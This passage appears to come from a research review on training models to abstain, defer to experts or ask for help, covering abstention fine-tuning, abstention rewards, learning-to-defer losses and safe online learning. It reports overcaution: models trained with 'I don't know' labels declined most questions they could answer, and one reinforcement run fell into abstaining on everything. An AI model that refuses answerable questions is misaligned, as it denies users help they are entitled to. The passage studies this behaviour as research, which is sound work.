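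Recovery data also improved success from a normal start, presumably because policies make mistakes during ordinary runs too. The gate contributed to this improvement. When the researchers kept it fully open, success fell from 80% to 70% for runs with a normal start and from 85% to 70% for runs that began in a failed state. They trained each policy only once, so some of these differences may be due to the random seed.

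Using human recoveries saves substantial collection time. At the average collection rates, 50 robot recoveries and 300 human ones take about 96 minutes. Training on 80 robot recoveries, which take roughly as long to collect, gave a success rate of only 60% from a failed state. But human recoveries could not replace robot ones. With only 20 robot recoveries, adding 600 human ones brought the rate to just 75%.

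The failed states in the tests were new variations on the failures in the training data, such as a disc sitting near its groove at a different angle. The results therefore don't show whether the gate would respond to a kind of failure missing from that data. The policy also has no output for giving up. If the brush rolls out of reach, the gate can at most signal that a recovery is needed, and the robot will attempt one.

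### Replacing wrong answers with "I don't know"

Researchers usually create examples of abstention for language models by finding out which questions the model gets wrong. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) ask a model every question in a training set and compare its answers with the correct ones. They then add "I am sure" to the training answers for questions it got right and "I am unsure" to the rest. The main version keeps the correct answer in both cases, so the model still practises stating facts it doesn't know, but it also learns to mark them as uncertain. A variant replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty, and later researchers have often used "I don't know".

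Another version decides what to flag without using the correct answers. It samples ten answers to each question and labels half the questions, those with the most varied answers, as unsure. This generally worked better than checking one answer, although a question will be labelled sure if the model gives the same wrong answer ten times.

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, also sampled ten answers from Llama 2 Chat 13B to each of 8,000 trivia questions. They compared two ways of turning these samples into training examples. The first produces one example per question, with a correct answer as the target if at least one of the ten samples is correct, and an apology for not knowing otherwise. The second keeps all ten samples and replaces each wrong one with an apology. If the model gets a question right three times in ten, the first method produces one correct answer,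 while the second produces three correct answers and seven apologies.

They measured missed abstention and over-deferral separately. In the table, "declined when it should" covers questions that neither the original model nor the new one got right, and "declined needlessly" covers questions that the original model got right.

| Method | Declined when it should | Declined needlessly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
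| Original model | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Telling the model it may decline | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| One decision per question | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| One decision per sampled answer | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

The second training method abstains more often in both columns, and the loss may explain why. A model that fits the seven apologies and three answers assigns a 70% probability to an apology. In the tests it always gave its most probable response, so it would decline this question every time. The method effectively raises the threshold for answering from one correct sample in ten to about half. The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

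#### Why each model needs its own labels

Whether "I don't know" is the right target depends on the model as well as the question. If a developer reuses labels from a weaker model, the new model will learn to decline questions it can answer. Labels from a stronger model will train it to answer questions it knows nothing about. Kang and colleagues' experiment showed that the labels also have to match the questions that are unfamiliar to the new model.

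Labels can go out of date even for the same model. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward for correct answers only, and its accuracy on one set of factual questions rose from 38.7% to 56.3%. "I don't know" labels made before that training would afterwards have been wrong for at least 17.6% of those questions. Kaplan and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can also make a model lose facts, so it may no longer be able to answer a question labelled as one it can answer.

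*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) studies models that look up documents before answering. It bases the training target on whether the model and its documents together can supply the answer. A label made without the documents could teach the model to decline a question it could answer from them.

### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels by scoring the model's current answers. In the version Gao and colleagues use, the model answers the same question several times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

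Giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer can lead to what Gao and colleagues call the "abstention trap". Suppose a group of eight responses contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. The average score is −0.75, so the abstentions score above average and become more likely. This is reasonable if the model would never get the question right. But if it gets the question right one time in 20, a group of eight still contains no correct answer 66% of the time. Most groups are like this early in training, so the model may learn to abstain before it has produced many of the correct answers it is capable of. In one run, it ended up abstaining on every question. All the responses then earned the same score, so none was above average and learning stopped.

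KARL's reward depends on whether any response in the group is correct. If at least one is, a correct answer earns 1 point, while abstaining or answering wrongly earns −1. If none is, abstaining earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. This rule alone doesn't avoid the trap, because abstaining still scores higher than answering in groups without a correct answer. KARL therefore begins with a stage that rewards only correct answers on half the training questions, scoring abstention the same as a wrong answer.

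The other half of the questions is also necessary. When the whole first stage rewarded only correct answers, the model completely stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not restore the behavior. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model still produces, so if earlier training has nearly eliminated a response, the model may need some demonstrations of it before rewards can have any effect.

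The researchers trained on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They also tested on biomedical questions and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Each entry gives the percentages of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, declined to answer and answered wrongly.

| Method | Search queries | Biomedical | Multiple-choice science |
|---|---|---|---|
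| Asked to abstain when unsure | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 | 81.7 / 0.3 / 18.0 |
| R-Tuning, with "I don't know" labels | 24.8 / 56.8 / 18.4 | 27.9 / 65.6 / 6.5 | 10.3 / 87.8 / 1.9 |
| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0 | 71.9 / 18.1 / 10.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5 | 80.0 / 9.1 / 10.9 |

KARL greatly reduced wrong answers on all three sets with little or no loss of correct ones, though the two more cautious methods gave fewer wrong answers on most of these tests. KARL may still defer too often on search queries. The model trained only to be correct answered 56.3% of them correctly, 13.6 points more than KARL, so KARL's model probably declines some questions it could have learned to answer.

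KARL's test of what a model knows would not suit multiple-choice questions. With four options, eight random guesses include at least one correct answer 90% of the time, so training on these questions would treat nearly all of them as answerable and penalise abstention, even if the model knew nothing.

#### Penalising needless abstention

A question can also be unanswerable for everyone. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) give the example of having to find $x^2 + y$ with no information about $y$. They first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on about 4,600 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of roughly 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable problems.

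For an unanswerable problem, the model gets 0.3 points for saying "I don't know", or a full point if it also correctly identifies what is missing. For an answerable one, it gets 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for saying "I don't know". The table shows how changing the −1 penalty affects the result.

| Model | Declined unanswerable questions | Declined answerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
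|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| No penalty | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 63.9% | 22.8% | 57.1% |
| Penalty of 1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

Without a penalty, the model declined more than a third of the questions it should have answered. With the full penalty, it declined answerable questions at close to the original rate, but still declined unanswerable ones about seven times as often as before. It also identified the missing information in 55.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 0.6%.

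The last row is direct evidence of what happens when the training data omit the cases that call for abstention. That model almost never declined to answer. It was also about 10 points more accurate on answerable questions than the full model, so learning to abstain lowered accuracy on those questions.

Prompting alone achieved some of the benefit of training. Five worked examples in the prompt, one with an unanswerable question, raised the original model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2%. With these examples, the model also declined 23.2% of answerable questions.

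The rewards do not train the model to admit that a problem is too hard for it. If it has no chance of solving a problem, a guess earns 0, while "I don't know" earns at most 1 if the problem is unanswerable and −1 if somebody else could solve it. Abstaining therefore has a higher expected reward than guessing only if the problem is more likely than not to be unanswerable. An assistant that should refer difficult cases to a specialist would need different rewards.

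### How far abstention carries over

Early results suggested that abstention transfers well. Zhang and colleagues called refusal a "meta-skill" after training models on some subjects and testing them on others. They measured how well a model's confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones. On unfamiliar subjects, their method, R-Tuning, beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons and did worse in the other two.

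Yang and colleagues tested their trivia-trained models on 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023. The models could not have learned the answers, and the one trained on every sampled answer declined 86.2% of the questions, so its tendency to abstain transferred. It was worse at choosing when to abstain on another set of general questions, where it needlessly declined 24.4% of those the original model had answered correctly, compared with 15.9% on the trivia set.

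Gao and colleagues found a much more serious problem with R-Tuning. On the multiple-choice science questions, the tuned model declined 87.8% of the time. The original model had failed to answer only 18.3% of those questions correctly, so the tuned model must have declined many that the original got right, amounting to at least 69.5% of the whole set. A user who looked only at wrong answers would miss this, because they fell from 18% to under 2%.

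These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. Zhang and colleagues mostly measured how well confidence ranked answers, and that ranking can stay good even when a model declines far too often. Yang and colleagues' tests all used short questions with free-form answers, like their training data, whereas the science questions came in a different format. The model may have learned to abstain when a question looks unfamiliar, much as Jang and colleagues' robots held still for sentences that did not sound like commands. The labels are also unlikely to fully explain the results. Qwen 2.5 7B trained with R-Tuning declined 87.4% of the search queries, the kind of question it had trained on, so it was overcautious even before the format changed.

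KARL transferred better, declining only 9.1% of the science questions. Abstain-R1's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by 58.7 points on a test built largely from the same sources as its fine-tuning examples, but by only 10.1 points, to 40.1%, on a separate benchmark, Abstain-QA.

### Comparing the expert's action with a worse one

Other methods keep the original demonstrations and add actions the expert did not take. An ordinary demonstration shows that the expert clicked on a $15 blue shirt, but doesn't show what was wrong with the $30 red one. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang and colleagues have a language model propose other actions in each recorded situation, then carry out those actions and record what happens next.

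They use these results in two ways. In the first, the model learns to predict the outcome of each action, including any error messages, before it trains on the expert's actions. In the second, the model sees both outcomes and explains why the expert's choice was better, and is then trained to produce that explanation followed by the expert's action. For the shirts, the explanation might be that the red one costs more than the customer's $20 limit.

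For Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods raised success on a simulated shopping site from 47.3% to 58.6% and 58.2%. Seeing the outcomes seems to be important, since success fell to 25.0% when the model wrote explanations without them. Predicting outcomes also raised success on unfamiliar household tasks, from 63.3% to 78.1%.

Another test, closer to the problem of missing cases, changed tasks that involve software tools by removing a tool, leaving out a required detail or making the conversation much longer. The best method raised the average success rate over these changes from 5.3% to 13.8% for the smallest model, but only from 6.7% to 8.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. The averages don't show how much of the improvement came from detecting a missing tool or detail. The training would not necessarily teach a model to do this, because it shows what an error message looks like but not what the expert would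 do after seeing one.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, use the same kind of pair without carrying out the alternative action. They show the model both actions in random order and reward it for picking the expert's. The model writes its own reasoning without being given a correct explanation. They then train it with ordinary imitation learning.

With Qwen3-8B, this extra stage raised the average score on a set of simulated science experiments from 21.9 to 32.9. Using the same number of passes for more imitation instead left the score at 22.0, so the gain did not come from longer training. Success on unfamiliar household tasks rose from 79.9% to 83.6%, though this difference is within the variation between runs.

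Neither study measured deferral, and the method could make models worse at it. Both studies assume that the expert's recorded action is better than the alternative. Suppose the expert usually asks for help in some situation, but a success filter has removed those recordings and kept the few in which the expert carried on. If the model generates asking for help as the alternative, the training pair labels it the worse choice. Behaviour cloning on the same recordings would also lower the probability of asking, but this method explicitly trains the model to reject it. The pairs would teach deferral only if they included cases where the expert deferred and the alternative was to carry on.

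### Scoring confidence against outcomes

If an agent can reliably estimate its chance of success, it doesn't have to learn when to stop, because someone else can set the threshold for stopping. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a language model agent to state its confidence at every step. The agent attempted each task six times, and training compared each stated confidence with that attempt's outcome.

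The main reward for a confidence $c$ is

$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time in a certain situation. If it says 20%, its average reward is $1 - (0.2\times0.8^2 + 0.8\times0.2^2) = 0.84$. Saying 50% earns 0.75 on average, and saying 90% earns 0.35. Pretending to be certain of failure earns 0.80, so exaggerated caution doesn't pay either. In general, if the true chance is $p$, the average reward is

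$$1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

which is highest when $c = p$. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

Hathidara tested this with Qwen 2.5 7B on simulated household tasks, of which it completed about 20%. The calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 under four versions of the reward. The agent's success rate hardly changed.

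Hathidara points out that much of this improvement came from learning that success is rare. Failed attempts take more steps, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that predicted a 5.7% chance of success at every step would have a calibration error near zero but couldn't distinguish a promising attempt from a hopeless one. Its average squared error would be $0.057\times0.943$, or 0.054. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so by this measure they were little or no better than the constant prediction.

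Other measures show a modest real gain. The AUROC for telling whether one of the first three steps came from a successful or a failed attempt rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

#### Tasks and attempts

An agent can score well on these measures by recognising difficult tasks, even if it can't tell whether its current attempt is going well. To separate the two abilities, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no clear improvement. Across different tasks, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90, but only one version's gain was clearly more than chance.

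The clearest change was that the agent recognised difficult tasks sooner. At the first step, before any feedback, the overall AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The training helps explain this, because when all six attempts at a task fail, the agent is trained to be less confident on that task at every step, including the first. Only tasks with mixed results provide examples of what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one.

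This skill could let an agent hand back a task at the start, but it would be less useful for deciding when to abandon an attempt that has gone wrong. Even at the start, the gain was limited. If the agent attempted only the half of the tasks it was most confident about, it succeeded about 36% of the time both before and after training.

The result for attempts was better in a set of text adventure games, where the AUROC for attempts at the same game rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps. The gain disappeared over the full game. Hathidara trained a new agent for these games, so the result shows that the method can work in another setting, but not that confidence learned on household tasks would be reliable in a game.

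The method also requires the outcome of every attempt, so the agent has to carry on even when it predicts that it will fail. In a simulated house, this only takes computing time. For the coma patients whose doctors withdrew life support, the outcome of continued treatment is unknown, so Shen and colleagues had to train on experts' estimates instead.

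## Learning when to hand over to an expert

The decision to hand over should depend on the expert's chance of being right as well as the model's. If the model has a 60% chance of making the correct diagnosis but the doctor on duty has only a 55% chance, handing over makes a mistake more likely. Methods for learning to defer take both chances into account. For each case, the system either answers or passes the case to an expert, and it is trained to make the final answer right as often as possible, whoever gives it.

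### Comparing the model with the expert

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, divide the system into two functions. A classifier $h$ picks an answer $h(x)$ for case $x$, and a rejector $r$ decides who answers, with $r(x)=0$ for the model and $r(x)=1$ for the expert. If $y$ is the correct answer and $m$ is the expert's, the joint loss is

$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\ne y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=0\} + \mathbf{1}\{m\ne y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=1\}\bigr]$$

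where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. A case adds 1 if whoever answered it was wrong, so the loss is the error rate of the model and expert as a team. It is lowest when the model always picks its most probable answer and the system defers whenever

$$P(m=y\mid x) \ \ge\ \max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

The system should defer when the expert's probability of being right on such a case is at least as high as the model's highest class probability. This assumes that both probabilities are accurate.

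Consider two patients:

| | Model's highest class probability | Expert's chance of being right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 85% | 95% | Expert |
| Patient B | 60% | 55% | Model |

The model is more confident about patient A, but A is the one it should hand over. With 100 patients like A and 100 like B, the rule leads to 5 + 40 = 45 errors, compared with 55 for the model alone and 50 for the expert alone. Handing over every case below 70% confidence would be the wrong choice for both patients and would lead to 60 errors, more than either alone.

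Experts handle some cases better than others, and they often have information that the model lacks, such as how the patient looks and talks. A fixed confidence threshold ignores these differences. It would be right if the expert were equally good at everything. Mozannar and Sontag also allow a penalty for using the expert's time. If each consultation counted as 0.12 errors, patient A should stay with the model, because the expert's advantage on that patient is only 0.10 errors.

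#### Training the option to defer

Gradient descent can't minimise a count of errors directly, so Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of classes and train with a smooth substitute:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\ln q_y - \mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\,\ln q_{\text{defer}}$$

Here $q$ is the softmax probability the network assigns to each option. The first term rewards the correct answer, as in ordinary training. The second rewards deferring on every case the expert got right.

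Behaviour cloning on data without deferrals can only push the deferral score down. With this loss, the gradient with respect to that score is $2q_{\text{defer}} - 1$ when the expert was right. This is negative while $q_{\text{defer}}$ is below one half, so training raises the score. The network can therefore learn to defer without any examples of deferral, though training requires the expert's answer and the correct answer for each case.

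With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training produces the rule above. If there are two possible diagnoses, the ideal network assigns 44% to patient A's more likely diagnosis and 49% to deferral. For patient B, it assigns 39% to the more likely diagnosis and 35% to deferral.

An engineer could also train the classifier alone, train another model to predict when the expert is right, and compare the two. This leads to the same rule if both models are good enough, but it can waste a simple model's limited capacity. Suppose a doctor is always right about the larger of two groups of patients, and the classifier can draw only a straight line between diagnoses. If the classifier is trained alone, its line will be a compromise between the groups and may fit both badly. If it is trained jointly with the rejector, the larger group can go to the doctor and the line can fit the smaller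 one.

### The expert decisions that training needs

The method assumes that every training case includes the expert's decision and the correct answer, and that the training cases come from the same distribution as the cases encountered in use. Demonstration data that leave out hard cases violate the second assumption.

Suppose the records contain only routine cases, in which the model is right 97% of the time and the expert 95%. The best rule for these records is never to defer. On hard cases, the model may be right only 50% of the time and the expert 80%, but the records contain no hard cases from which to estimate these figures. The system therefore has to extrapolate from routine cases to decide when to defer on hard ones, and there is no way to check from the records whether it does so correctly.

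Another problem is that when the expert passed on a hard case to someone else, the record contains no answer $m$ from that expert. In the earlier example of 200 hard cases, the expert completed 80 and deferred on 120. Suppose the expert was right on 72 of the 80 and would have been right on half of the other 120. The expert's true chance of being right on a hard case is $(72+60)/200$, or 66%, but the estimate from the completed cases alone is 90%. If the model is right on 75% of all 200, the system will hand over cases that it should have kept. In practice, the expert might pass such a case to a specialist whose decisions are not in the data, and the outcome would then depend on that specialist.

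The correct answer can be missing too, as it is for patients whom doctors never tested. A hospital could fill some of these gaps by asking doctors to assess a random sample of cases, including ones they would normally refer to someone else. This takes doctors' time, but it adds information that more routine records would not.

#### Choosing among several experts

When several experts are available, the system should defer to the one most likely to be right, provided that expert is more likely to be right than the model. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard loss trains poorly in this setting. This loss adds a term for every expert who was right, so a case that ten experts get right has 11 times the weight of a case that none gets right. Training therefore concentrates on cases that most experts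 find easy.

One proposed fix rewards only whichever correct expert currently has the highest score. The loss then lowers the scores of the other experts, including those who were also right. A specialist needed only for a rare disease may lose out to a generalist on common cases early in training and never recover. Montreuil and colleagues instead give each expert a separate yes-or-no output, so raising one score doesn't lower another. In their synthetic tests, this preserved the rare specialists. It also did better than the standard loss in all 36 matched comparisons on a set of clothing images.

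### Experts whose accuracy changes

An expert's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

The deferral rule then has to depend on the time $t$:

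$$P_t(m_t=y\mid x)\ \ge\ \max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

If the doctor's chance of being right about patient A falls from 95% to 80% late in a shift, the model should keep the case.

Mou and colleagues tested two ways of learning this rule. The first gives the network a separate deferral output for each position in a work session. The second uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps, and gives it the expert's recent results as an input. The main test used sessions of 50 images and simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

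| Annotator | Rule that ignores time | Separate rule for each position | Rule using recent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |

The researchers also replayed the annotators' actual answers, 200 from each. The recurrent version gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain could be chance. Withholding the expert's recent results reduced the gains by at most 0.36 points, so most of the improvement came from learning how accuracy usually changes over a session. The recent results were more useful when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

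In a test with chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist, the average AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.837. The researchers had exaggerated the radiologist's drift to make the methods easier to tell apart, so real gains would probably be smaller. Most of the experiments also made the simulated expert's accuracy depend only on the time, not on how hard the case was, so they provide little evidence about whether tired experts do especially badly on hard cases.

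The system learns whether the expert was right only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired expert, it gets no data showing when the expert has recovered. This is a selective labels problem, except that the missing outcomes are the expert's. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check the expert's performance.

### Handing over early enough

The methods so far treat each case separately, but a treatment decision affects the patient's condition at the next decision. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) therefore compares deferring now with deferring one step later.

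They illustrate the problem with a patient on pills, whom the model would keep on pills and the clinician would switch to an injection. Suppose the patient has an 80% chance of recovery if the clinician decides today, and 70% if the model continues the pills today and the clinician takes over tomorrow. The patient may look the same tonight either way, so a system that considers only immediate results would have no reason to defer today, even though waiting lowers the chance of recovery.

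Let $V_{\text{model}}$ be the expected long-term outcome if the model decides at time $t$, and $V_{\text{expert}}$ the outcome if the clinician does. Both assume that the system will continue to defer in later steps whenever its rule tells it to. The system defers now if

$$P\bigl(V_{\text{model}} < V_{\text{expert}} - c\bigr) > \tau$$

where $c$ is the cost of calling the clinician and $\tau$ is a threshold. Joshi and colleagues recommend a smaller $c$ in critical care than for chronic illness, so that the system calls for help more readily.

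The probability reflects uncertainty about how patients' conditions develop. The method uses past records to sample many plausible models of this process, and the process may change over time. It works backwards through each model from the last step, because today's values depend on later deferrals. If deferring now is better by more than $c$ in 65 of 100 sampled models, the estimated probability is 65%, and a system with $\tau = 0.6$ defers.

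The choice of $\tau$ matters most where records are scarce, because there it largely determines whether the system carries on or defers. If the data contain almost no information about either choice and the starting assumptions treat them alike, the sampled models will split roughly evenly, and the cost $c$ will bring the probability that deferring is better somewhat below 50%. With a threshold of 0.6, the system will then carry on by default in unfamiliar situations, while with a threshold of 0.2 it will usually defer.

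Joshi and colleagues report a better trade-off between long-term outcomes and the number of deferrals in synthetic, semi-synthetic and real data. Their method also separates the sources of uncertainty behind a deferral, so the clinician who takes over can see why it happened. The method learns how clinicians act from records at the hospital where it will be used. If those records omit patients whose doctors stopped treatment, its estimate of what a clinician would do will also omit stopping.

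### An expert the learner has never met

Sometimes there are no expert decisions to learn from. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a "novice" policy masters a set of training tasks without an expert present. It then faces unfamiliar tasks, such as a larger maze or blocks in new colours, with an expert available. At each step, a coordination policy decides whether the novice or the expert acts, and it can return control to the novice after the expert has taken over.

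Their benchmark, YRC-Bench (from "yield and request control"), has 19 environments: 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 simulated robot tasks. Each step under the expert's control subtracts $\alpha\bar R$ from the reward, where $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, $\bar R$ is 0.1. Leaving the whole task to the expert then earns a net 5 points at $\alpha = 0.5$ and nothing at $\alpha = 1$. The final score combines results for several values of $\alpha$, since the appropriate penalty for using the expert is higher in some settings than others.

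#### Setting a threshold without the expert

Most methods need a threshold for calling the expert, but the expert isn't available during training to help set one. Danesh and colleagues therefore train a weaker novice on fewer tasks and use it in place of the novice, with the real novice in place of the expert. They then use the threshold that works best for this pair on the training tasks. In 14 of the 19 environments, the best result came from one of the methods that used this procedure.

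#### Which methods did best

The study compared 23 methods, and none was best in more than 3 environments. Calling the expert at random, with a tuned probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. This may be because an occasional expert action can free a stuck novice whenever it comes, but the study did not test this explanation. Methods that called the expert when the novice's output probabilities showed low confidence did significantly better than a novelty detector in 10 environments.

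To estimate how well a coordination policy could do, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train policies with access to both the expert and the test tasks. The best practical methods often did much worse than these policies, especially in the video games and robot tasks. The main weakness was the simple threshold rules themselves rather than the choice of threshold. Setting thresholds with perfect knowledge of the test conditions improved most results very little, but replacing the rules with the policies from reinforcement learning led to large gains in 10 of the 19 environments.

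The specially trained policies also did better in 15 environments when they received the raw observations instead of only the novice's internal features and output probabilities. Danesh and colleagues take this as a sign that a novice trained only to act alone doesn't develop a clear internal signal of when it needs help. Probes on fine-tuned language models found useful signals, but those models had first learned from much more varied data.

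The experts in the benchmark were trained policies or scripts, which may be more consistent than people. The researchers also left out environments in which they could not build a suitable weaker novice, so the stand-in procedure may work less well elsewhere.

### When asking for help can guarantee safety

A learner could also start with no demonstrations and ask for help as it goes. It would need to ask often enough to be safe but gradually become independent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows when this is possible.

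At each step $t$, the learner sees a situation $x_t$ and either takes an action $a_t$ or asks a mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what to do and the learner does it. Let $\mu_t(x_t,a_t)$ be the chance of getting through the step without a catastrophe, meaning any harm that nobody can repair. The learner never sees these chances. Its regret after $T$ steps is

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\bigl(x_t,\pi_m(x_t)\bigr) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,a_t)$$

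where $\pi_m$ is the mentor's policy. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all $T$ steps minus the learner's. The chances multiply, so small risks add up quickly: a 0.1% risk at each step leaves only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Making mistakes rarer on average is not enough unless the total extra risk also shrinks.

#### Why asking rarely can fail

The first result is that a learner's worst-case regret approaches 1 if it asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of steps as $T$ grows. In that worst case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The only general alternative is to keep asking constantly.

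The proof uses a situation described by a single number between 0 and 1. Suppose this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections and there are two possible actions. In each section, one action is completely safe and the other carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The safe action varies from section to section without any pattern, so asking the expert in one section reveals nothing about the others.

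Over a million steps, a learner that asks for help 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. It has to guess in those sections and will be wrong about half the time, or in roughly 450,000 steps. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about $e^{-450{,}000/40{,}000} = e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

#### When the mentor's policy can be learned

The learner can do much better if it can work out the mentor's rule from a limited number of answers. Suppose a doctor operates whenever a spot on an X-ray is larger than a certain size. By asking a few well-chosen questions, the learner can estimate that size closely and then predict the doctor's decision on spots it has never asked about.

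Plaut and colleagues use standard measures of how hard a class of policies is to learn, such as the VC dimension. For a choice between two actions, the VC dimension is the largest number of situations in which the class allows every possible combination of choices. It is 1 for rules with a size threshold, because no threshold would make the doctor operate on the smaller of two spots but not the larger. It is 10,000 for the mentor with 10,000 unrelated sections, and in the proof it grows with $T$.

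The positive result requires that the policy class have a finite VC dimension and that situations not concentrate too heavily in a few tiny regions. The second condition is unnecessary if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, but this is a stricter requirement, and even simple threshold rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension. The learner must also know the policy class in advance, and the class must include the mentor's policy.

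Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero as $T$ grows. It keeps a weighted set of candidate policies. Occasionally, it asks the mentor at random and lowers the weights of the candidates that disagreed. Otherwise, it picks a candidate according to the weights. Before taking the action that candidate proposes, it looks for a similar situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took the same action. If none is close enough, it asks the mentor.

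The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the check for similar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be. The robot-gated corrections described earlier also call the expert in unfamiliar situations, but they lack this guarantee.

#### Knowledge must transfer between similar situations

The check for similar situations depends on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. In symbols, for any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

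$$\bigl|\mu_t(x,\pi_m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi_m(x'))\bigr| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

This means if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. The constant $L$ limits how quickly the risk can grow with distance. Suppose $L$ is 0.2 per millimetre and the mentor has given advice about a 3 mm spot. Following that advice for a 3.1 mm spot can then add at most 0.02 to the risk.

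Without this assumption, there could be situations where the mentor's action is perfectly safe but any other action is fatal, however closely they resemble earlier ones. The learner would then have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner that rarely asks for help cannot do this, even if the mentor's policy has a finite VC dimension.

Whether the assumption holds depends on how the system describes a situation. If the danger jumps at 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm should count as very different, but a description containing only the size in millimetres treats them as nearly the same. Novelty scores depend on the choice of features in the same way.

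#### Irreversible actions

In the 2024 analysis, the learner's only goal is to avoid catastrophe, and its regret is how much worse it does than the mentor would in the same sequence of situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this analysis to tasks in which the learner's actions determine what happens next and it also has to earn rewards.

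Trial and error doesn't help when a learner can't undo a bad choice. For example, a learner might have to choose between two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can't find out which is which until it has gone through one, and then it can't go back, so it has to ask an expert first.

Here regret compares two runs from the same starting point, one by the learner and one by the mentor. If the learner picks the wrong door, regret includes the reward it loses at every later step. Plaut and colleagues prove that the average reward lost per step and the rate of asking for help can both approach zero. The result covers infinitely many possible situations, so the learner may never see the same one twice. It requires the same conditions on the mentor's policy class, and what happens next must also vary smoothly between similar situations.

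The proof builds on the earlier kind of guarantee. A wrong step can lose at most the reward from all the remaining steps, so the total loss is at most $T+1$ times a measure of total extra risk. If that risk approaches zero as $T$ grows, the total loss grows more slowly than $T$, and the average loss per step approaches zero.

The guarantee takes effect very slowly when a situation has many features. With $n$ features, the limit on the share of steps in which the learner asks for help shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Ignoring constant factors, the limit after a million steps is about 3% with one feature, 53% with 10 and 93% with 100. Camera images have far more than 100 features, although a good summary of them might need only a few.

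Demonstrations of routine work might save the mentor's time for the unusual cases. Plaut and colleagues point out that the learner starts with no data, so it has to cover the whole range of situations by asking the mentor. An initial dataset would remove this need and could improve the guarantee considerably.

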